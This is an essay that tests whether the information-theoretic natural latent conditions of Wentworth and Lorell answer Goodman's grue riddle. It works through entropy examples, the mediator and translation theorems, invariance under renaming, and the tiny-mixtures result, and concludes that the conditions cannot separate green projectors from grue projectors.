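# Do the natural latent conditions escape Goodman's grue problem?

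## Goodman's riddle and the two natural latent conditions

The new riddle of induction, or grue problem, is a puzzle about which predictions a set of past observations supports. Nelson Goodman set it out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), in the fourth section of the third chapter. More recently, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study when two minds (human or artificial) can count on having matching concepts, have used the term "natural latent" for a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that meets two conditions from information theory. The conditions refer only to probabilities, not to words, definitions or the history of a language, so they might do what Goodman thought logic could not, and explain why "green" is a better basis for prediction than "grue".

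### Green, grue and bleen

Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t was green. Each of these emeralds seems to support the generalisation that all emeralds are green, and so the prediction that the next one will be green too. Goodman introduced the predicate "grue", which is true of things examined before t if they are green, and of other things if they are blue. Since the emeralds in the sample are green and were examined before t, they are also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". The two generalisations differ only in what they imply about emeralds that nobody examines before t, which would be blue if all emeralds are grue and green if all emeralds are green.

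Goodman's riddle doesn't require any emerald to change colour. On his definition, "all emeralds are grue" can be true if each stone keeps one colour throughout and the green stones all happen to turn up early and the blue ones late. Some readers took "grue" to describe temporary stages of a thing instead, but Goodman remarked in *Problems and Projects* (1972) that basically the same riddle arises either way.

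The problem extends beyond emeralds. In a footnote, Goodman let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is grue, and if all emeroses are grue, then roses examined after t will be blue. With enough freedom in choosing predicates, observations of green emeralds support any prediction about anything. Goodman was criticizing the attempt to define confirmation by the logical form of sentences, a project Carl Hempel had done most to develop. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form, so form cannot distinguish them. Goodman called a predicate projectible when its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones, and the riddle is to say what makes green projectible and grue not.

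Most people first object that the definition of grue mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap, for example, wanted to restrict induction to purely qualitative predicates, which refer to no particular time or place. Goodman's answer uses a partner predicate, "bleen", which is true of things examined before t if they are blue, and of other things if they are green.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
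| --- | --- | --- |
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" and had to learn "green" from a dictionary would find it defined as true of things examined before t if they are grue, and of other things if they are bleen. For this speaker, the definition of green is the one that mentions a date. Let C = 0 for green and C = 1 for blue, T = 0 for examined before t and T = 1 for not, and G = 0 for grue and G = 1 for bleen. Then G is the exclusive-or of C and T (it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1), and C is the exclusive-or of G and T. The same operation therefore defines each pair of predicates from the other. So we cannot reject grue because its definition mentions a time or is longer, since the grue speaker can make the same objection to green just as well.

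Goodman's solution, in the next chapter, was that "green" is better "entrenched" than "grue", because people have projected "green" many times, in both successful and unsuccessful predictions, and "grue" hardly ever. This solution depends on the history of human language use, and many readers have wanted one that depends on what the world is like.

The philosopher of science John D. Norton argues that the symmetry is perfect only in contrived cases, such as an impoverished world that contains emeralds and almost no other physical facts, or a world in which someone has rewritten all of science in grue-like terms, including the descriptions of wavelengths and instruments. In those cases, Norton holds, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" either describe the same physical facts or differ in some way nobody could state, so an account of induction that distinguished them would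 deserve suspicion. He argues that in ordinary settings the symmetry fails and the riddle loses what was new about it. If Norton is right, a formal test is not defective just because it gives the same result under a complete and faithful change of vocabulary. Cases where only part of the vocabulary changes are harder.

### Two flips of one coin

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one small example can illustrate all the quantities needed here. Two coins look alike, but one lands heads nine times in ten and the other lands tails nine times in ten. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it twice. X1 and X2 are the two results, and Λ (capital lambda) is which coin was picked.

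The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the average of −log2 P(x) over its values. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first flip, so H(X1) = 1 bit. The second flip also has 1 bit of entropy for someone who hasn't seen the first. But someone who has seen the first flip land heads has good reason to think the coin is the heads-prone one, and should give the second flip an 82 per cent chance of heads (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The remaining uncertainty, H(X2|X1), is 0.68 bits. The difference between 1 and 0.68 is the mutual information, I(X1;X2) = 0.32 bits, which measures how much seeing one flip reduces uncertainty about the other.

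Next, suppose someone reads the label on the coin. The second flip now has a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of heads, depending on the coin, and an entropy of 0.47 bits. Also learning the result of the first flip changes neither the chance nor the entropy. So the flips are independent given Λ, i.e. I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. All 0.32 bits of information that the flips share come from the coin.

### Mediation and redundancy

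A latent is a variable, like Λ here, added to a model to explain how the parts of a system are related. Someone has already divided the system into these parts, which are the low-level variables X1, X2 and so on. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) put two conditions on a latent.

Mediation says that the parts are independent of one another given Λ. For two parts,

P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) · P(x2 | λ)

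for every value λ that can occur. Few real variables meet this exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard gauge, in bits, of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the true probabilities and the ones this formula would give. With two parts the error is simply I(X1;X2|Λ). In the coin example it is zero.

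Redundancy says that one can work out Λ from each part alone. In the exact case there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). In the approximate case the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing any one part is small:

H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every i.

Their example is a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches, where any patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or within a stated error. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature reading, and two chunks some distance apart have nearly independent microscopic states once the temperature is fixed.

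The two-coin example satisfies mediation well but redundancy badly. After one flip, 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about which coin it was remain. Using bigger parts reduces this uncertainty. If each part is a batch of three flips, H(Λ|Xi) falls to 0.14 bits, and with batches of five it falls to 0.04. Wentworth and Lorell give the same advice for a thousand rolls of a die with unknown bias. Their error bound grows with the number of parts, and it is much better to treat the rolls as two batches of 500 than as a thousand separate variables. So the size and choice of the parts affect how natural a latent looks, even in an ordinary case like this one.

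For an exact natural latent over two parts, redundancy requires that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability one, which is a fixed constraint between the parts. Mediation requires that the parts be independent given the shared value of f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell show that the converse also holds, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts satisfy such a constraint and are independent given the shared value. For example, suppose each part consists of two fair bits, the first common to both parts and the second private to each. Each part has 2 bits of entropy, the parts share 1 bit, and the common bit satisfies both conditions exactly. Only eight of the sixteen combinations of values can occur, because the common bit must be the same in both parts.

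### The weaker form of redundancy

In the March 2025 draft of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker condition, which requires only that one can drop any single part without losing information about Λ. The bicycle's colour meets it if one can still tell the colour with any one pixel hidden. For two parts, X1 and X2, each must screen off Λ from the other, so a person who has seen either part learns nothing more about Λ from the other. In symbols, I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) are both zero, or at most ε.

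The weak form does not require the parts to determine Λ. If we attach the result of an unrelated fair coin flip to Λ, the weak condition still holds, because neither part carries information about the flip, but the strong condition fails by one bit. In the two-coin example with single flips, the weak error is 0.21 bits and the strong error is 0.47. The strong form implies the weak form, since X2 cannot provide more information about Λ than X1 leaves undetermined.

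In the exact case, one can also get from the weak form of redundancy back to the strong one. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and weak redundancy. Each value x1 implies a probability distribution over Λ, and so does each value x2. Weak redundancy forces these two distributions to agree whenever x1 and x2 can occur together. The distribution is then a variable that one can compute from either part alone, so it satisfies the strong condition, and Wentworth and Lorell state, without proving it there, that it still mediates. Proposition 15 of *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a study of self-reproduction, gives a closely related general result. If each of two variables screens off a third from the other, the third depends on them only through their Gács–Körner common information, which is the most detailed variable that one can compute from either of the two alone.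 A corollary is that when every combination of values has positive probability, the third variable is independent of the pair. Exact natural latents of any interest therefore need impossible combinations, as in the example with the common bit, and ordinary noisy systems have only approximate ones.

The approximate case was harder. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, whose title calls the weak form "stochastic" and the strong form "deterministic", argued that a latent with small weak-form errors guarantees one with small strong-form errors. One step in the argument was invalid, and the post's authors could not repair it. About a year later, in August 2026, they linked a new proof. The strong form is the relevant one from here on, and Wentworth and Lorell now prefer it. In the post that accompanied the September 2025 paper, also called *Natural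 Latents*, they complained that the weak form had put an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything", namely the extra assumption that two agents' latents are related only through the parts.

### A mediator fixes every redundant variable

The central theorem connects the two conditions even when different variables satisfy them. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and another variable Λ′ can be computed from either X1 or X2 alone, then Λ determines Λ′.

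The proof for two parts is short. Choose any value λ of Λ. Given λ, X1 and X2 are independent, and therefore f1(X1) and f2(X2), which are functions of them, are independent too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are the same variable, namely Λ′. So given λ, Λ′ is independent of itself. For any value a, this means that

P(Λ′ = a | λ) = P(Λ′ = a and Λ′ = a | λ) = P(Λ′ = a | λ)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each possible value of Λ′ is certain or impossible given λ. Therefore λ determines the value of Λ′. The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates the same argument by treating Λ as the only pipe between X1 and X2. Any information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe.

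With errors, the conclusion becomes a bound. Let ε_med be the mediation error of Λ and ε_red the redundancy error of Λ′. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but one can also get it from a few standard facts about entropy. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into what X1 would remove and what X1 would leave:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ, X1).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), since extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty, and redundancy caps that at ε_red. The other term, I(Λ′;X1|Λ), is at most I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ), which equals I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2). The first part of this sum is the mediation error, and the second is at most H(Λ′|X2), which redundancy also caps at ε_red. The total is therefore at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

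Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior over the bias. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Let the parts be the two batches of flips, let Λ be the bias, and let Λ′ be the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second determines it up to 0.058 bits of remaining uncertainty. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The second batch lets one estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so Λ′ is in doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

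Putting 0.058 into the bound gives H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias almost determines the median. Because one of the two redundancy errors is zero, keeping them separate in the derivation above removes the factor of two and lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The median is not itself a natural latent, because it fails as a mediator. Knowing only that heads prevailed leaves the bias anywhere between one half and one, so each batch still carries a good deal of information about the other. The theorem still applies, because it requires each variable to meet only its own condition.

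A variable that meets both conditions is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, meaning that it determines every other variable that one can read off each part alone. Any two exact natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they differ only in the labels on their values. For approximate latents, these results hold up to a few bits of error.

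In Goodman's riddle, let X1 be the colours of the emeralds that people examine before t and X2 the colours of those they examine later. Projecting from X1 to X2 means using the information they share. If a natural latent exists over these two parts, it captures all of that shared information and no more, and any two people who find one will find the same one. They don't need a shared vocabulary to do this, but they do need to agree on some things beforehand, which the next theorem covers.

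### Translation and its three assumptions

Wentworth and Lorell state the problem in terms of two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same environment. They draw on W. V. O. Quine's point that two theories can make identical predictions and still have completely different internal structures. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Under three assumptions, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

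One assumption of the theorem is that Alice and Bob share the predictive distribution, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to the joint values of the parts, though they may disagree about other things. A person who projects green and a person who projects grue expect different colours after t, so they do not share a predictive distribution and the theorem does not apply to them. It applies to people who agree about what the later emeralds will look like and differ only over how to describe or explain it.

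Another assumption is that the agents divide the observables in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell state explicitly that "the agents can agree (or converge) on some way to break up X", but they do not derive this. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but say the mathematics does not depend on this, so the theorem holds equally for divisions that nobody would think of using.

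The third assumption is that both agents' latents mediate between the parts, meaning that Alice's latent and Bob's latent each fully explain how X1 and X2 are related.

Sufficiency follows from the mediator theorem, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so Bob's determines hers. With approximate latents, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. For necessity, X1 is itself a mediator, because once X1 is known, X2 gives no further information about X1. X2 is a mediator for the same reason. Bob could use either as his latent, and Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices. Her latent must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

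Bob's latent may contain much more information than Alice's. If she models a gas by its temperature, and he models it by its temperature and the history of its container, he can recover her variable from his, but she may not be able to recover his from hers unless his is also natural.

### Renaming and mixing

The second assumption leaves open what happens when someone redescribes the system. Some redescriptions lose no information, because each old description corresponds to exactly one new one. These lossless redescriptions come in two kinds, which the natural latent conditions treat very differently.

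Renaming changes the values of each part separately and one-to-one. For example, swapping "heads" and "tails" in the record of the second flip renames the values of X2 and leaves X1 unchanged.

Mixing is a one-to-one redescription of the whole system in which at least one new part depends on several old parts. For example, replacing the two flips with the pair "result of the first flip" and "whether the two flips match" mixes them, though one can still recover the second flip from the pair.

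Whether the step from green to grue renames the values of each part or mixes the parts depends on what the parts are. If they are individual emeralds, and it is settled for each one whether anybody examines it before t, the step only renames each emerald's colours. Green becomes "grue" and blue becomes "bleen" for emeralds examined before t, and the names are swapped for the rest. If a stone's colour and the time of its examination are separate parts, whether it is grue depends on both, so replacing colour with grue mixes them.

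## The view that the conditions are immune: renaming values changes nothing

When the parts of a system are individual emeralds, switching from green and blue to grue and bleen only renames the values of each part. Both natural latent conditions depend on the probabilities of those values, which renaming does not change. So one can argue that the riddle does not arise, because people who speak of grue and people who speak of green will find the same natural latents if they expect the same things to happen. The mathematical part of this argument is correct and has a short proof, but whether the argument answers Goodman depends on the assumption that both groups have the same expectations.

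### Why renaming leaves every error unchanged

Let Y1 = g1(X1) and Y2 = g2(X2), where g1 and g2 are one-to-one functions. The two functions can differ from each other, which matters for grue, because the names change places only for the later emeralds. Y1 has the value g1(x1) in exactly the cases where X1 has the value x1, so the two events have the same probability. This also holds for combinations of values, including the value of Λ:

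P(Y1 = g1(x1), Y2 = g2(x2), Λ = λ) = P(X1 = x1, X2 = x2, Λ = λ).

The entropy of any group of variables depends only on the list of probabilities of their joint values. Renaming puts new names beside the numbers on that list and leaves the numbers alone. So H(Y1,Λ) = H(X1,Λ), H(Y1,Y2,Λ) = H(X1,X2,Λ), and so on. Both errors are sums and differences of entropies of this kind:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1,Λ) + H(X2,Λ) − H(X1,X2,Λ) − H(Λ)

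H(Λ|Xi) = H(Λ,Xi) − H(Xi)

No term on the right changes when Y1 and Y2 replace X1 and X2, so neither error changes. The same argument works for n parts, where the mediation error is H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X1,...,Xn|Λ). It also works for the weak form of redundancy and for renaming Λ's own values.

A latent that meets the conditions in one vocabulary therefore meets them in the other, with exactly the same errors. Anyone who can compute Λ from X1 can compute it from Y1 by undoing the renaming first.

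The functions must be one-to-one. Suppose two stones always have the same colour, green or blue with equal probability, and a clerk records the second stone only as "coloured", merging the two values into one. That record contains no information about the shared colour, so the redundancy error rises from zero to one bit.

### Widths, temperatures and other continuous parts

Many real parts vary continuously, and differential entropy, the analogue of entropy for continuous variables, does depend on how one writes the values. It replaces the sum in the entropy formula with an integral over a probability density. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, notes that "size 1" and "size 2.54" can describe the same object if one speaker uses inches and the other centimetres. If the widths of some emeralds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation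 of 0.1 inch, their differential entropy is −1.27 bits in inches and +0.07 bits in centimetres.

Mutual information doesn't have this defect. Suppose two jewellers measure each stone, and their measurements follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The measurements share 1.20 bits whether they are in inches or centimetres. Mutual information is the sum of the two separate differential entropies minus the joint one. Moving from inches to centimetres adds 1.34 bits to each separate entropy and twice that to the joint entropy, so the changes cancel. The same happens for any smooth one-to-one renaming of each part, which is why these renamings don't change the mediation error.

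Renaming values also leaves the redundancy error unchanged if Λ has discrete values, such as green and blue, even when the parts are continuous. When Λ is continuous, like a temperature, its differential entropy given a part depends on the units of Λ and can be negative, so it can't serve as an error. One can instead use the weak form of redundancy, since it consists of mutual informations, or round Λ to the nearest degree. But rounding requires a choice of scale. A Fahrenheit degree is smaller than a Celsius degree, so the same thermometer will usually leave more uncertainty about the nearest Fahrenheit degree. This complication doesn't arise for emeralds that are either green or blue.

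### Emeralds in two vocabularies

Let part i be the colour of emerald i, and suppose it is fixed for each stone whether anyone examines it before t. Relabelling green and blue as grue and bleen is then one-to-one for every stone, so the proof applies.

Suppose a mine has a common colour Λ, green or blue with equal probability. Given Λ, each stone independently has that colour with probability 0.95, so mediation is exact. Observing one stone leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and observing a batch of three leaves 0.04.

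Someone who thinks in terms of grue and bleen can describe the same mine. For her, if the common colour is green, each early stone is grue and each late stone is bleen, each with probability 0.95. If three late stones are bleen, bleen and grue, she gives a 95 per cent probability that the common colour is green, as anyone else would after seeing two green stones and a blue one. Her redundancy errors are 0.29 and 0.04 bits. "Common colour" is the same latent for her, though her description of it is clumsier.

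Renaming can reverse which hypothesis other criteria favour. One such criterion is to prefer whichever hypothesis gives every emerald the same label. In the green vocabulary this favours "all emeralds are green", since on the grue hypothesis the label changes from green to blue at t. In the grue vocabulary it favours "all emeralds are grue", since on the green hypothesis the label changes from grue to bleen at t. Goodman's symmetry defeats criteria of this sort, but a criterion stated in terms of mediation and redundancy gives the same answer in both vocabularies.

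A natural latent also matches up the values of different parts. In the simplest case, two stones always have the same colour. Redundancy requires that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), so f1 and f2 send green to the same value of Λ, and green in the early stone belongs with green in the late stone. A person who starts with grue and bleen will find that grue in the early stone belongs with bleen in the late one. Her word "grue" therefore groups two values that do not belong together, which gives her a reason to coin a word for things that are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. That word means "green". Given the probabilities, then, the conditions favour green over grue whatever language someone starts with, whereas Goodman's own solution, entrenchment, depends on that language.

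A similar argument applies to "emerose". The evidence about emeroses consists of early emeralds, and the prediction concerns late roses. For anyone who thinks the colour of emeralds is no guide to the colour of roses, the two parts share no information, so only a constant is an exact natural latent.

This also fits Wentworth and Lorell's observation that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate can look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and name those latents. A child who already has "common colour" as a latent needs only to learn which sound goes with which value.

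### Yudkowsky's test for a useful word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed a test of this kind in 2008. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, he asked when a combination of properties deserves its own word. His example is "wiggin", for a person with green eyes and black hair. He argued that the word is useful if green-eyed people are more likely than average to have black hair, or if people with both features tend to share some further trait, such as a taste for ketchup. Otherwise, he argued, the word misleads, because it implies that the group is worth distinguishing when membership in it predicts nothing else about a person.

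He connected this with code lengths. An efficient code describes an event of probability p in about −log2 p bits. In one of his tables, one value of a variable has probability 3/8 and one value of another has probability 1/4. They would occur together with probability 6/64 if they were independent, but they actually do so with probability 8/64. Describing them separately takes about 3.4 bits, and a single word for the combination takes 3.

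Another of his examples contains an exact natural latent. System X has eight equally likely states, system Y has four, and their states are always both odd or both even. X has 3 bits of entropy, Y has 2 and the pair has 4, so they share one bit. Either system alone determines the parity, and X and Y are independent given the parity. If somebody renumbered the states of X at random, "odd" would no longer pick out the right four states, but the two groups of four would remain, and so would the shared bit.

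Yudkowsky summarized his advice as drawing boundaries around concentrations of unusually high probability density in "Thingspace", an imagined space where each thing's position represents its properties. Readers immediately asked how distance is measured in this space. One of them pointed out that (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is in a straight line, but the two are equally far away if we add up the differences along each axis. The reader was right that density depends on the choice of coordinates. If a variable is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its square has half of its probability below 0.25, so a concentration appears that wasn't there before. Renaming values can change the density in this way, but it doesn't change the mutual information in Yudkowsky's account, which is the only part the natural latent conditions keep.

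### Norton and complete redescription

Norton's argument about symmetric descriptions is the best answer to the worry that a test unaffected by names misses something important. In Newtonian gravitation, adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes no motion, because the motions depend only on differences in potential. Physicists don't ask which constant is the right one, and would distrust a method of inference that singled one out.

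Norton constructs a grue-like case with the same feature. In it, every length and duration doubles at t and every mass halves. Leaving gravity aside, all the laws of physics keep their form, and the speed of light and Planck's constant keep their numerical values. An emerald that reflected light at 550 terahertz before t reflects it at 275 terahertz afterwards, which is infrared. But every clock, prism and colour swatch has changed to match, so no instrument gives a different reading. Norton concludes that "emeralds stay green" and "emeralds turn infrared" describe the same facts here, and that past observations should support both equally. People who hold the two theories assign the same probabilities to all the readings, so they satisfy the translation theorem's assumption of shared predictions.

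His second example removes the facts needed to compare stones. Emeralds are carved as left hands, right hands or spheres, and each sits in its own space, unconnected to the others. "Reft-handed" means right-handed if examined before t and left-handed otherwise. Nobody can carry a glove from one space to another, and no law of physics distinguishes left from right, so a hand in one space is neither the same as nor opposite to a hand in another. Norton argues that "all emeralds are right-handed" and "all emeralds are reft-handed" then have the same content, which is that no emerald is a sphere. Renaming left and right in any one space changes no fact, and a good test should give the same result before and after.

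In the ordinary world, we can try the same glove on early and late emeralds, and one that fits an early reft-handed emerald will not fit a late one. Norton also insists that whether two descriptions state the same facts is a factual question, and that we can't settle it by showing that they translate into each other. For example, gravitational and electrostatic potentials both vary inversely with distance, and multiplying by −1 turns one formula into the other, yet masses attract and like charges repel.

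There are therefore two kinds of grue speaker. One has ordinary expectations but describes them in odd words, saying "bleen" when she means that a late emerald will be green. The other expects late emeralds to be blue. The invariance proof concerns the first kind, but Goodman's riddle is about the second, for which the same proof has an awkward consequence.

### Opposite predictions with zero error

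Suppose only one of two emeralds is examined before t. Let P be the predictive distribution of a person who projects green, and P′ that of a person who projects grue.

| | P | P′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early green, late green | 1/2 | 0 |
| Early blue, late blue | 1/2 | 0 |
| Early green, late blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| Early blue, late green | 0 | 1/2 |
| Information the two stones share | 1 bit | 1 bit |
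| Mediation error of "colour of the early stone" | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy error of "colour of the early stone" | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction after seeing an early green stone | late stone green | late stone blue |

In each column, "colour of the early stone" is an exact natural latent. We can compute it from the early stone by looking, and from the late stone either by looking (under P) or by looking and swapping the colours (under P′). Once we know it, observing one stone gives us no further information about the other. Every quantity in the conditions has the same value in both columns, but for any given colour of the early stone, the columns predict opposite colours for the late stone.

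We get P′ from P by exchanging green and blue for the late stone, and the proof above shows that such an exchange leaves every error unchanged. So every predictive distribution that projects green has a counterpart that projects grue with exactly the same errors, and no rule based only on the size of the errors can distinguish between them. The conditions therefore can't be used to choose between P and P′, for the same reason that they are immune to renaming.

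The grue projector can equally well argue that the latent matches up values across parts. Under P′, f1 sends green to the same value that f2 sends blue to, so early green belongs with late blue. "Grue" therefore keeps matching values together, and "green" is gerrymandered. Both people can follow Wentworth and Lorell's advice to name their natural latents, and they will name different things.

The translation theorem does not help two people whose predictions differ. Here the predictions differ as much as possible, because P and P′ give no probability to any outcome in common. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is therefore infinite. When we write down P, we have already decided that the late emerald will look like the early one, and the conditions then accurately describe that decision.

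Evidence from before t does not help us choose between P and P′ either. Both distributions give an early green stone probability 1/2. If there were a thousand early stones instead of one, they would all share a colour under both distributions, which would still differ only about the late stones. Someone who begins by giving P a probability of 0.99 and P′ a probability of 0.01 will keep those probabilities after any number of early green stones. Norton describes a similar Bayesian answer, which gives "all emeralds are grue" a much lower prior probability than "all emeralds are green". Observations of green emeralds raise both probabilities, but the grue hypothesis stays improbable because it started out improbable. He adds that Bayesians must still show that a calculus devised for games of chance can deal with every form of uncertainty, but he regards this as a general problem, not one that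 grue creates. Even if they can, the grue hypothesis is improbable in this answer because of the prior, not because of the natural latent conditions.

One could reply that P is not simply an opinion, because it reflects how emeralds really are. In a similar exchange under Yudkowsky's post, one reader wanted to add that we should draw boundaries around high density "to the best of our knowledge and belief", and others answered that a probability distribution already describes somebody's knowledge. If so, the grue projector has a distribution too. If instead there is a true distribution, the conditions applied to it would favour green, but we would have to know something about the late emeralds to know which distribution is the true one.

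### Some doubt about grue

Few people are certain of either P or P′. If someone gives weight 1 − δ to P and δ to P′, for some δ between 0 and 1, the late stone matches the early one with probability 1 − δ. "Colour of the early stone" still mediates exactly, but the late stone no longer determines it with certainty. The redundancy error is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.

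| Weight on P′ (δ) | Redundancy error, bits | Information the stones share, bits | Chance that the late stone is green if the early one is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.919 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 | 1% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The error measures how undecided the person is between green and grue. It rises as δ goes from zero to one half, then falls as the person becomes confident of grue. The error is the same when δ is 1 per cent as when it is 99 per cent, even though the person makes opposite predictions in the two cases.

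The table also shows that exact natural latents are fragile. For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, all four combinations of colours are possible, so only a constant meets redundancy exactly. A constant mediates only if the stones are independent, which happens when δ is one half, so no exact natural latent exists at any other value in between. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects" that one per cent of noise destroys. An earlier post, *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), relates the two conditions to older measures of what two variables have in common. Redundancy corresponds to the Gács–Körner common information, and mediation to a quantity due to Aaron Wyner, the least information about the pair that a latent needs to make the two parts independent. For the emeralds with δ at 10 per cent, the Gács–Körner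 figure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.53 and Wyner's figure is 0.87. Each figure is the same when δ is 90 per cent, so these older measures also fail to separate green from grue.

### Tiny mixtures

The two people in the emerald example disagree badly, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) shows that even people who disagree only a little may not share natural latents. Its example uses two parts, X1 and X2, of a million bits each. Under a distribution P0, X1 is random and X2 is an exact copy of it, as with a perfect communication channel. Under Q0, the channel has broken and X1 and X2 are independent. One agent believes P0 but gives Q0 a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion. The other believes Q0 and gives P0 the same probability.

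The divergence between the two agents' distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, since it would take about that much evidence to persuade either agent of the other's opinion. This is small for a system of two million bits. For the agent who trusts the channel, X1 itself is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and it can't be recovered from the late end of the channel only in the one case in 2⁵⁰ where the channel has broken. The error in that case is a million bits, so the average error is about 2⁻³⁰ bits, or a billionth of a bit. For the agent who thinks the channel has broken, a constant (empty) latent is natural. It satisfies redundancy exactly, and its mediation error is again about 2⁻³⁰ bits. So each agent has a latent that is natural for almost any practical purpose, but one latent contains a million bits and the other contains none.

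Adjusting the sizes can make the errors arbitrarily small while the gap between the latents grows exponentially relative to the divergence. So no theorem can guarantee that distributions within ε of each other have natural latents that agree to within a fixed multiple of ε.

The post suggests three responses. The first is to measure closeness differently, though that could mean giving up useful mathematical properties of divergence in bits. The second is to have both agents look for latents of a single true distribution. The third is to require a particular kind of natural latent, built by drawing a new value for each part from its probabilities given the other parts. In the channel example, the two agents' latents of this kind still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents' conclusions about the system from a given value of the latent differ by only about 100 bits on average.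 An addendum from July 2024 extends this result to all pairs of distributions, with a bound that grows with the number of parts and that the post calls "mediocre".

For Goodman's purposes, the result and the emerald example reveal separate weaknesses. The agents in the channel example have different latents, whereas those in the emerald example can have the same latent and still disagree. Suppose Alice gives grue a weight of 1 per cent and Bob gives it 99 per cent. Their distributions are 6.5 bits apart, and "colour of the early stone" is a natural latent for both with an error of 0.081 bits. A theorem that guaranteed matching latents to people with nearby distributions would be satisfied here, but Alice would still expect green and Bob blue. The bound in the addendum does not help with P and P′ themselves either, because it depends on a divergence that is infinite in their case.

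Some readers of the post doubted that robustness was desirable. One observed that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can overturn a researcher's model of the brain, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes change which concepts a person uses. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a latent and a probability for each hypothesis, rather than look for a single latent over the mixture. This is a natural way to think about grue. The latents belong to the hypotheses, and the probabilities of the hypotheses determine what one expects after t.

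A follow-up post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), proves that a latent that stays natural whatever the weights in a mixture is also natural under each distribution in it. The converse is false, because the latent "colour of the early stone" is exactly natural under both P and P′, but its error in the mixture reaches one bit when the weights are equal. The question behind the theorem was what makes a marker's redness the same property as a car's redness, which is close to Goodman's question of what makes an early emerald's colour the same as a late one's.

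### The reply from sampling

Many philosophers think grue needs no special theory because ordinary statistics already rules out the inference. If every lobster someone has seen was red, but all of them had been boiled, it would be foolish to conclude that all lobsters are red, because the colour depended on how the sample came about. The grue inference has the same fault. Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that we may project a property from a sample only if its members would still have had the property without the feature that defines the sample. A green emerald that we examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, because a green emerald that nobody examines before t is bleen.

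This is a convincing diagnosis of why we don't project grue, but it needs a repair to handle "emerose". An observed green emerose would still have been green if it had not been observed, but it would not have been an emerose. Jackson and Robert Pargetter later required that neither the property nor membership of the population depend on the observing.

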